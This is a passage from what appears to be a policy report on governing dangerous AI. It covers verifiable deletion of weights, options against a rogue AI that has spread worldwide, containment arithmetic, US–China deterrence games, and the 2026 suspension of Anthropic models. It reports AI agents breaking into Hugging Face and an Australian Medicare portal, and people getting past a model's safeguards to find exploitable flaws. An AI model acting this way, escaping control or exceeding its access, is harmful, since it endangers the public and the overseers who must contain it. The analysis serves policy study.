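If a developer trained a model that turned out to be too dangerous to keep, it could delete the model, but Barnett points out that it might be unable to prove to another government that it had done so. When the United States scrapped B-52 bombers in the 1990s, it cut them up and left the pieces in the desert, where Russian satellites could see that each wreck meant one fewer bomber. Deleting a file shows only that one copy is gone, and an inspector who finds empty drives cannot rule out copies elsewhere.

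Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training makes it harder because it leaves many copies of the weights. A tamper-proof log would help, but someone with physical access to the hardware might be able to extract the weights without leaving a record. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, and the developer may have the strongest reason to keep a copy.

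He therefore thinks that once a developer creates such a model, the minimum response should be to monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to move the weights. Even that could come too late if someone had already taken a copy. A hidden copy is harmless until somebody runs it, so monitoring chips can partly make up for the lack of proof that no copy exists. But if eight chips are enough to run the model, a rival government will probably assume that someone is running a hidden copy.

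The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights rather than delete them. Investigators may need the weights as evidence, but the weights of an especially dangerous model would also still be worth stealing.

### Extreme measures against a system that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. It covers only measures that the country might take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and only for a threat severe enough to justify causing enormous damage.

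One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and many data centres might have similar protection. The attack could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

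Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, since banks, emergency services and power companies depend on it. The largest network operators could do it by no longer sharing the routes to their networks, but the US government would need to control nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably abroad.

Vermeer thinks it might be easier to target the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers stopped. A capable AI might also not need the names.

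Physically disconnecting the whole internet seems impossible to him because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, about 600 undersea cables, and private and satellite links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main cable groups could disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

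He also considers using specialised AI tools against the hostile system. Some would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needed, while others would find and erase it. These tools would do less collateral damage if they worked, but they are speculative and might get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His study leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These look more promising against any system that needs advanced chips, because only a small fraction of the computers on the internet could host it.

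A government would also have to be sure who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US security officials found attribution essential to shaping the international response. If a government mistook another country's hackers for a rogue AI, using some of Vermeer's options could start a war.

### Whether containment can have gaps

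Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses "containment" in a much wider sense. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, it means society's ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage, by means ranging from engineering to treaties. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) apply similar thinking to world politics. They argue that climate policy depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, while AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because "a single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage". They conclude that AI governance "can have no gaps" and must cover every country and every stage from making chips to using models. They also want an international body to be able to have an extremely dangerous model taken down.

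Elsewhere in the essay they ask only that governance be "as impermeable as possible", which is a much easier standard to defend. They also admit that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading. They predicted that open versions would appear two or three years after the leading models, but Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 was about four months. The world has survived those releases, so "one is enough" can apply only to a model much more dangerous than the ones people have downloaded so far.

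Even for such a model, partial containment can be worth a great deal. Suppose that without any containment, breakouts would occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that containment prevents a share $s$ of them. The chance of getting through $t$ years without one is

$$e^{-\lambda(1-s)t}$$

In an invented example, AI systems break out once a year on average without containment, so the chance of getting through three years without a breakout is about 5%. Containment that prevents 80% of breakouts raises that chance to 55% and lengthens the average wait for the first breakout from one year to five. An imperfect barrier is therefore still useful, even though a single breakout can be disastrous.

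Bremmer and Suleyman's claim is stronger when people can easily exploit a gap in the rules. If strict rules in one country send every reckless developer to another, $s$ may be close to zero. This is less of a worry for training, because a developer who moves would have to bring tens of thousands of chips or find them in the new country. Weights are a serious worry, because one lax company can publish a model that people everywhere can download.

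The extra time also has to be long enough to finish the work it is needed for. Aguirre accepts that limits on computing will become harder to maintain as hardware and methods improve, but says they would still provide "valuable time". A few months is enough to repair some software, but a secure meter inside AI chips could take five to eight years to develop and spread, so even the five-year average in the example might not be enough.

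A government can raise $s$ only where it has some control. If it can prevent 80% of potential breakouts at home but none abroad, and half would start abroad, the overall share prevented falls from 80% to 40%, and the average wait falls from five years to 20 months.

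## Enforcing limits between rival states

A government can license, inspect and contain every developer on its territory and still face a dangerous system built abroad. A foreign company could publish the system's weights, or a rival state could keep the system secret and use it to gain a military lead. Domestic law can't prevent either, so the government needs the other state's cooperation or some way to compel that cooperation.

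A government that restrains only its own developers may not do so for long because, as Barnett points out, a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think national standards are promising for governing how people use AI, but much less so when states are competing to develop it.

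### Why both sides might race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain frontier development or race ahead. The table gives invented values for the results, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one point more by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced.

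Now suppose they sign an agreement to restrain themselves, and a state that races in secret gets caught with probability $p$. The other state then starts racing too, and each gets 1. Cheating an honest partner is worth $4 - 3p$ on average and honesty is worth 3, so cheating pays only if $p$ is below one third. More generally, let $T$ be the value of racing unnoticed, $R$ the value of mutual restraint and $C$ the value of getting caught. Honesty is the better choice when

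$$p > \frac{T - R}{T - C}$$

The more a government expects to gain from being the only one with superintelligence, the higher the chance of detection has to be. If it values that position at 10 rather than 4, $p$ has to exceed 78%. Penalties lower this threshold, to 47% if sanctions reduce the value of getting caught from 1 to −5.

Better detection also reduces how much the two states need to trust each other. With the values in the table and $p$ at 50%, a state should keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to keep it too. With $p$ at 90%, that threshold falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the honest state detects cheating early enough to catch up. If inspectors discover a training run only after it ends, the rival already has the finished model, so $p$ should count only violations detected in time.

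The values depend on what each government believes about the danger. If both thought that whoever built superintelligence would probably lose control of it, racing alone might be worth less than 3, and neither would want to cheat. If only one of them thought so, the other would still race.

### A verified halt

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Barnett's plan for restraining AI is based on this draft.

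The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. To enforce this, it requires each state to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into data centres that the other parties can monitor, and chip factories to supply only those centres. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit, so at first the parties could safely ignore smaller clusters.

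That would change if training methods kept improving. If they became six times more efficient each year, a 16-chip cluster running for a year could, two years after signing, match a training run that would have taken about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations when the parties signed. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient or easier to spread across small sites.

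Each state would have to convince the others that it was complying. Barnett expects this to be difficult for military data centres and classified research programmes, which governments may not want foreigners to see. Refusing access causes a problem even if the site is empty, because the rival cannot know that it is. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett thinks the parties could use diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, to deal with a few countries that stay outside the agreement.

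If the parties stop trusting the monitoring equipment, they could show each other everything that runs on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would be convincing, but a state would lose the income and services it gets from existing models, which the agreement otherwise lets people keep using. In the game, better verification raises $p$ but can also reduce the value of mutual restraint.

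The research restrictions look like the weakest part. Inspectors can count chips in a data hall, but to verify these restrictions they would have to establish that nobody in a country was working on certain ideas. Barnett is somewhat hopeful because few people can advance the frontier, and a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed. But those people could move to a country that refuses to let inspectors track them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

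### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's bid for AI dominance threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. A state that succeeds may be able to dictate to all the others, and a state that loses control of its AI puts everyone in danger. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go on to bomb the data centres. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt such a bid.

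Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

In the game, $p$ would now be the chance that the rival notices the project and stops it. If the rival had a 70% chance of noticing the project and a 50% chance of then stopping it, $p$ would be 35%. That is just enough to deter a state that values winning at 4, but far too low to deter one that values it at 10. A threat of war could strengthen deterrence by making getting caught much worse than a 1, but only if the threat were believable.

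Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles Cold War nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on what its spies think an AI system will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in a 2025 essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

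The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign spy would be looking for something less obvious, such as whether a company's models had begun to improve their successors without much help. But a frontier data centre is hard to hide, and a spy who can read employees' messages might learn more than a regulator who reads the company's official reports.

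Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information. They are right, because a government may hold back if it thinks its rival would probably notice. But uncertainty can also encourage a government to take the risk, especially if it thinks it is losing the race anyway.

Sabotage also has to be recognisable to deter anyone. An attack that looks like a hardware fault is less likely to start a war, but the victim may repair the machines and continue. If the victim knows it was sabotaged but not by whom, it may retaliate against the wrong country. Runaway agents make this more likely, because an accident at one country's laboratory could look like a deliberate attack by its government.

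To keep such a conflict from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Remote sites would reduce deaths, though they might also make an attack more tempting. Transparency would help most, but states willing to grant it would already have part of what a verified agreement requires. The paper lists setting thresholds for escalation and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked problems" that technical fixes alone can't solve.

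Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers and their methods intact. The victim can start again, perhaps underground or at many smaller sites, so the attacker may have to keep attacking. If the target were American or Chinese, each attack would be on the territory of a nuclear power. MAIM gives governments good reason to be nervous about an open race, but it seems a poor way to enforce a precise limit.

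### One international developer

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a third arrangement, an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI and states give up developing their own. They say it would require less invasive monitoring than a system that supervises AI development in every country, but might erode national sovereignty.

The idea of an AI monopoly was inspired by a nuclear proposal. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, recommended that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not need to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. Under an AI monopoly, any large training run outside the authority would likewise break the rules, so inspectors would not need to read its data or code.

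A monopoly has less of this advantage over a complete halt, because a ban on all large training runs is just as easy to interpret. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips under either. A monopoly would also keep producing better models, and a member that stole the weights could catch up without a large training run of its own.

A state would lose more sovereignty by joining an international monopoly than by signing a treaty that limits compute. A state that leaves such a treaty still has its own chips and engineers, whereas one that leaves a monopoly may have neither. While it remains a member, its army and economy would depend on an organisation that other states help to run. In Krasner's terms, the state would keep its recognition but give up much of its freedom from outside interference. Whoever controlled the organisation could also become more powerful than any government.

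The attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control failed at the first stage. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first and refused to give up its own veto over punishments. Countries setting up an international AI monopoly would also have to agree on who goes first, and the country in the lead would have the most to hand over.

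One state could also gain a monopoly without any agreement, by getting so far ahead that the others could not catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this "perhaps not unlikely" and raise more ethical concerns about it than about any other option. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether an international monopoly, a verification system or an agreement to stop the technology spreading is most feasible. An agreement to stop the spread has the best precedent, in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it mainly restricts countries that don't yet have the technology, so it would do little about a race between two countries that already have it.

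### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The START treaties show that states can inspect each other without trusting each other. Under New START, in force from 2011, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors visited a missile base, chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. Inspections continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them.

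Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification let two hostile governments maintain the agreement while both wanted it, but could not ensure that either would continue to want it.

The inspections were also limited. The host could cover its warheads, so inspectors could count them but not see how they worked. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that great powers have never accepted monitoring as intrusive as the IAEA's in countries without nuclear weapons. Cyber weapons would be harder still to inspect. They depend on secrecy, so even listing them for an inspector would compromise them, whereas stored explosives can be counted without becoming less useful.

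That is a good argument against inspecting a model's hacking tools, or its weights, which a dishonest inspector could steal. It applies much less to chips, because counting them does not make them less useful. An AI agreement modelled on START should therefore concentrate on hardware.

Small counting errors matter more for AI chips than for nuclear warheads. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a 1% error would have missed about 15 warheads, too few to change who would win a war. A 1% error in a count of 10 million AI chips would miss 100,000, which might be enough to train a frontier model.

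The hardest problem for any agreement may be that advanced AI has no substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ban on biological weapons fits this pattern, because the United States and the Soviet Union could rely on nuclear weapons instead when they joined it in the 1970s. Even so, the Soviet Union then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, and the treaty provided for no inspections. The START treaties also fit the pattern, because they left both sides with enough warheads to destroy each other.

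There have been few such technologies, so the lack of an example does not prove that states would never restrict one. States that stopped at the current level could also keep their existing models, which might partly substitute for better ones. And no earlier weapon threatened to escape the control of the government that built it, though this difference matters only if the leaders of both countries believe that AI could.

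### Where the US–China talks stand

Talks between China and the United States have so far concerned warning each other about accidents rather than limiting development. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

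*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Under the White House text, the next exchange is to take place "by November 2026".

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as November 27 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No result had been widely reported by December 4. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

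Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but not limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new agreement. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a strike or just approved a computer's recommendation, so $p$ is probably close to zero.

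The incident channel is more promising because neither side has to give up anything it wants to keep. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's got into the Australian portal, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick call to deny intent would help, though a government that had planned the attack would also deny it.

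The two sides first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer the other side's calls. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted there, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. According to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which republishes a Chinese commentary, the November agenda was to include definitions of serious risk and the scope and procedure for reporting. The commentary also calls for deadlines, and for consequences if a side fails to report.

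Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general rule. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, US officials might have had nothing to report through the channel for most of that time.

Few experts expect the talks to go much further soon. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to as much as the relationship allows. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two countries also keep fighting over chips. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that China's foreign ministry accused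 the United States on December 4 of building a "technological iron curtain". It also mentions a Chinese proposal to control exports of AI tools that can hack. If those controls covered the publication of model weights, they would do more to limit the spread of dangerous models than anything the two sides have agreed.

### Chips in exchange for a slower pace

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has suggested linking the dispute between the United States and China over chips to an agreement on AI development. The United States would give China more access to advanced chips, and both countries would limit how fast they develop frontier AI. The added access would give China a reason to accept limits that would otherwise preserve the American lead.

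In the game, giving China access to chips could make cheating easier or harder to deter. If access raised the value of mutual restraint for China from 3 to 3.5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 33% to 17%. But China could also use the chips to cheat. If they raised the value of racing unnoticed from 4 to 5 as well, the necessary chance would rise to 38%, higher than without the deal.

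Limits are easier to enforce on rented computing power than on chips that have been sold. Once the United States has sold a chip, it can't easily get it back. If Chinese companies instead rented computing power in a third country, the operator could monitor how much they used and cut them off if China broke the agreement. The American export rules of November 2026 restrict such rentals, so a deal would have to reverse part of them. China would also have to accept that a foreign operator could switch off its access.

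American leverage may also shrink. Gulf News says Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own. He thinks the Chinese chips are probably many years behind. That suggests China might want to be offered a better chip than the H200, but a better chip would also be more useful for cheating.

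The two presidents could discuss it again soon. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, less than a month before their trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. That deadline could push chips up the agenda, but it leaves little time to work out how either side would verify the other's pace.

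## States that depend on foreign AI

The United States and China can bargain over the pace of AI because they host its leading developers. Most other countries rent access to the best models from companies that answer to a foreign government. In June 2026 they learned that this access could end quickly.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own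 foreign employees. The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationalities. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), reported them offline the same day, so the shutdown took less than seven hours. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies using the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, some in the middle of a task. Allied governments had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Customers could still use Anthropic's older, less capable models.

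According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it is right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could still get from a Chinese developer.

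On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

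The company made concessions first, and foreign customers had no say in them. A letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters and cited by DW, included the condition that Anthropic proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. It promised American officials early access to its most advanced future models, and computing power to test them. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

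LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier American controls had focused on chips. Woodward and Rogoyski add that US law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. LBC also reports that the government had earlier blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the dispute caused the order, but without published criteria, a customer in Paris could not tell whether it had lost the model because of a security risk or a political dispute.

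The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep their access under any future order. They would also make it easier for the US government to cut foreigners off for longer, because no American customers would be complaining.

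### What the host state controls

The directive is strong evidence that highly capable AI need not run without restriction. A government stopped a hosted model in an evening with one letter, though it could not have recalled downloaded weights in the same way.

Only the host state had this power. A British minister could have banned British companies from using Fable 5, but could not have switched it off for anyone abroad or kept it running at home. A dependent state keeps its legal authority over what people do with AI on its territory, but its effective control is much weaker because the logs, safeguards and off switch are in another country. It may also depend on the developer to find out about an attack on its own systems, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

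The company can also withdraw a service for its own reasons. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that smaller states that rely on a few technology firms are less free to decide even whether to go to war, because a firm could revoke its services during the conflict. This argument is mainly about what firms are able to do, but a government that wants secure access still needs promises from both the supplier and the supplier's government.

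### Why most states cannot build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski think it is unrealistic for any country except the United States and China to avoid dependence on foreign AI by training a frontier model at home. They expect a frontier training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At the growth rates they cite, 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, the cost would rise from $1 billion in 2027 to between $14 billion and $43 billion in 2030.

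Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months. At that rate, a state could reproduce a $1 billion model from 2027 for about $44 million in 2030. It could always build a model as good as those from a few years earlier, but its rivals might be using a much better one. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

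Britain's public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in a year, but its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws only about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Spending heavily on AI does not necessarily make a state independent. The United States and China control most of the world's computing power for AI and produced all of the 50 top-ranked models. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and has its own family of models. It still depends on American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

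Self-sufficiency could also do harm if every country attempted it. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, expects governments that want complete domestic control to favour military projects over uses such as health care. He would prefer agreements under which governments share technology by default and must justify withholding it, with better access for partners who accept more transparency. The 2026 directive, which gave allies no reasons, makes such agreements more attractive to dependent states but harder for them to trust.

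### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial protections. The first is a set of guarantees from the host government, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, remedies, and exceptions for allies. Dependent states have some leverage to obtain these guarantees. For instance, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and American AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

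American policy has changed too often for a guarantee to be enough. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that gave 18 close allies preferential access to chips. The Trump administration withdrew them that May, and its 2026 directive at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

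The second protection is domestic inference, which means running models for government and essential services in data centres that the state controls. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also restore the four abilities over those systems, because officials could read the logs, identify the users, give orders to the operator and cut the power.

They suggest that a state use at least two independent model suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The weights should be stored locally, and staff should regularly practise switching to that model. The state also needs enough hardware to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3.

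Small countries can share the cost of a regional computing centre, but they would have to agree on who gets priority in a crisis. They should also keep fixing ordinary security weaknesses, because the AI-run attacks seen so far have mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on this almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model. This seems the safest of their recommendations, since it helps regardless of what Washington does.

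The June 2026 interruption was a mild test of how much a country needs these protections. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could fall back on older Anthropic models. An order that covered every American model for a year would do far more damage. The paper acknowledges that it is generalising from one case, but argues that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works.

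### The open-weight dilemma

An open-weight model protects a dependent state because nobody abroad can withdraw it. If Britain kept Kimi K3 as a fallback for its hospitals, neither the American nor the Chinese government could switch it off. But a criminal gang could use the same model to attack those hospitals, and nobody could take it away from them either.

Host and dependent states have different interests in open-weight models. When a good one is released, the United States loses some of the power it used in June, because people it cuts off have a substitute. Britain, which never had that power, faces more attacks but gains protection against the withdrawal of foreign models, so it might reasonably welcome a release that the American government would like to prevent.

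Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers will get nearly the best models anyway, so defenders need them too. This is right about weights already in circulation, but it is a much weaker reason to welcome the next release, which may itself give attackers a better model.

A dependent state could keep existing model weights as a fallback and still support limits on publishing more dangerous ones. Its fallback models would then fall further behind closed models, which they currently trail by months. Woodward and Rogoyski say much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, does not require a frontier model, so the lag may be acceptable for that work. But they warn that a lasting gap between attackers' and defenders' models would add to the advantages attackers already have.

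Another option is for a developer to license a closed model to an allied government, which would run it in its own secure data centre. Giving copies to thirty governments would be much less dangerous than releasing the model publicly, but each copy would be another target for spies. A dependent state's access is fully secure only if the host country gives up some control, so the United States would have to approve the export of a model that it could no longer switch off.

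States that fall back on open-weight models still depend partly on foreign governments. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to defend such models in public. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want states to store the weights rather than rely on downloading them from a website in an emergency.

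### Whether a stronger state can promise restraint

A country far ahead in AI might be able to do much worse than withdraw a service. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use superior AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They accept that such an advantage may prove impossible, but that rivals may fear it anyway, and they worry that a frightened rival might start a war to prevent it.

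The payoffs in their model imply that partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war now would lower the rival's payoff by 20 and losing its independence later would lower it by 100. The rival would attack only if it thought the chance of losing its independence was above 20%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 30% to 15% would therefore stop it from attacking.

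A government has to lose something by breaking its promise of restraint. Let $V$ be what an aggressive government would gain by trampling others and $m$ the loss that backs its promise. If it loses $m$ whatever it does later, it ends up with $V - m$ if it breaks its promise and $-m$ if it keeps it. Breaking the promise is better by $V$, however large $m$ is, so an aggressive government would accept the loss and wait for a chance to break it. If it loses $m$ only when it breaks the promise, it ends up with $V - m$ by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it has no reason to break it once $m$ is at least $V$.

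Such a penalty is hard to arrange, because $V$ could be enormous and a dominant country might no longer care about its reputation. Intentions can also change after an election or as a country nears dominance.

One proposal is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. At a minimum, this would be a public signal that officials would find awkward to reverse. In the strongest version, American models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty even if the US government ordered them to.

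Patell and Guest admit that nobody can yet make models refuse reliably. Within three days of Fable 5's release, for example, the government knew of a way around its safeguards. The government might also have the weights, which would let it train the refusals away. A rival would need to verify that the known models refused reliably and that there were no secret models. The models would also have to pass this reliability on to their successors, which might require making their goals hard to change. That would be dangerous if the goals were wrong.

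A second proposal would use mechanisms in the chips to prevent AI systems from having especially threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons. The technology could take several more years to develop. Even then, a model without those abilities could speed up ordinary research, and the military could turn the results into weapons.

The paper also suggests changes that need no new technology, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. In its view, no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Its hardest case is a rival certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Reassuring that rival might take technical breakthroughs as well as a major policy effort.

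None of this would have prevented the June withdrawal, because the United States could promise not to threaten a country's survival and still cut off its software. But one of the paper's more speculative ideas would give a dependent state some leverage. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today, and a much stronger America might take the chips back by force. The planned five-gigawatt AI campus in the United Arab Emirates will put American chips on foreign soil, but the United States set conditions for the host.

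## The case against restriction, and its alternatives

A government that wants foreigners to trust it with superior AI also has to persuade its own citizens to trust it. It needs powers to license models, inspect data centres and decide who may use the best systems, and a later leader could use those powers against opponents. Some critics think these powers are more dangerous than the AI they would control. Others think society could live with widely available AI if it improved its defences, or if developers built AI systems that refused to break the law.

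### How AI could help someone seize power

Anyone who attempts a coup needs accomplices. Even a dictator relies on soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse an order or warn the public. Suppose a coup needs $n$ people, and each has a probability $r$ of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is

$$(1-r)^n$$

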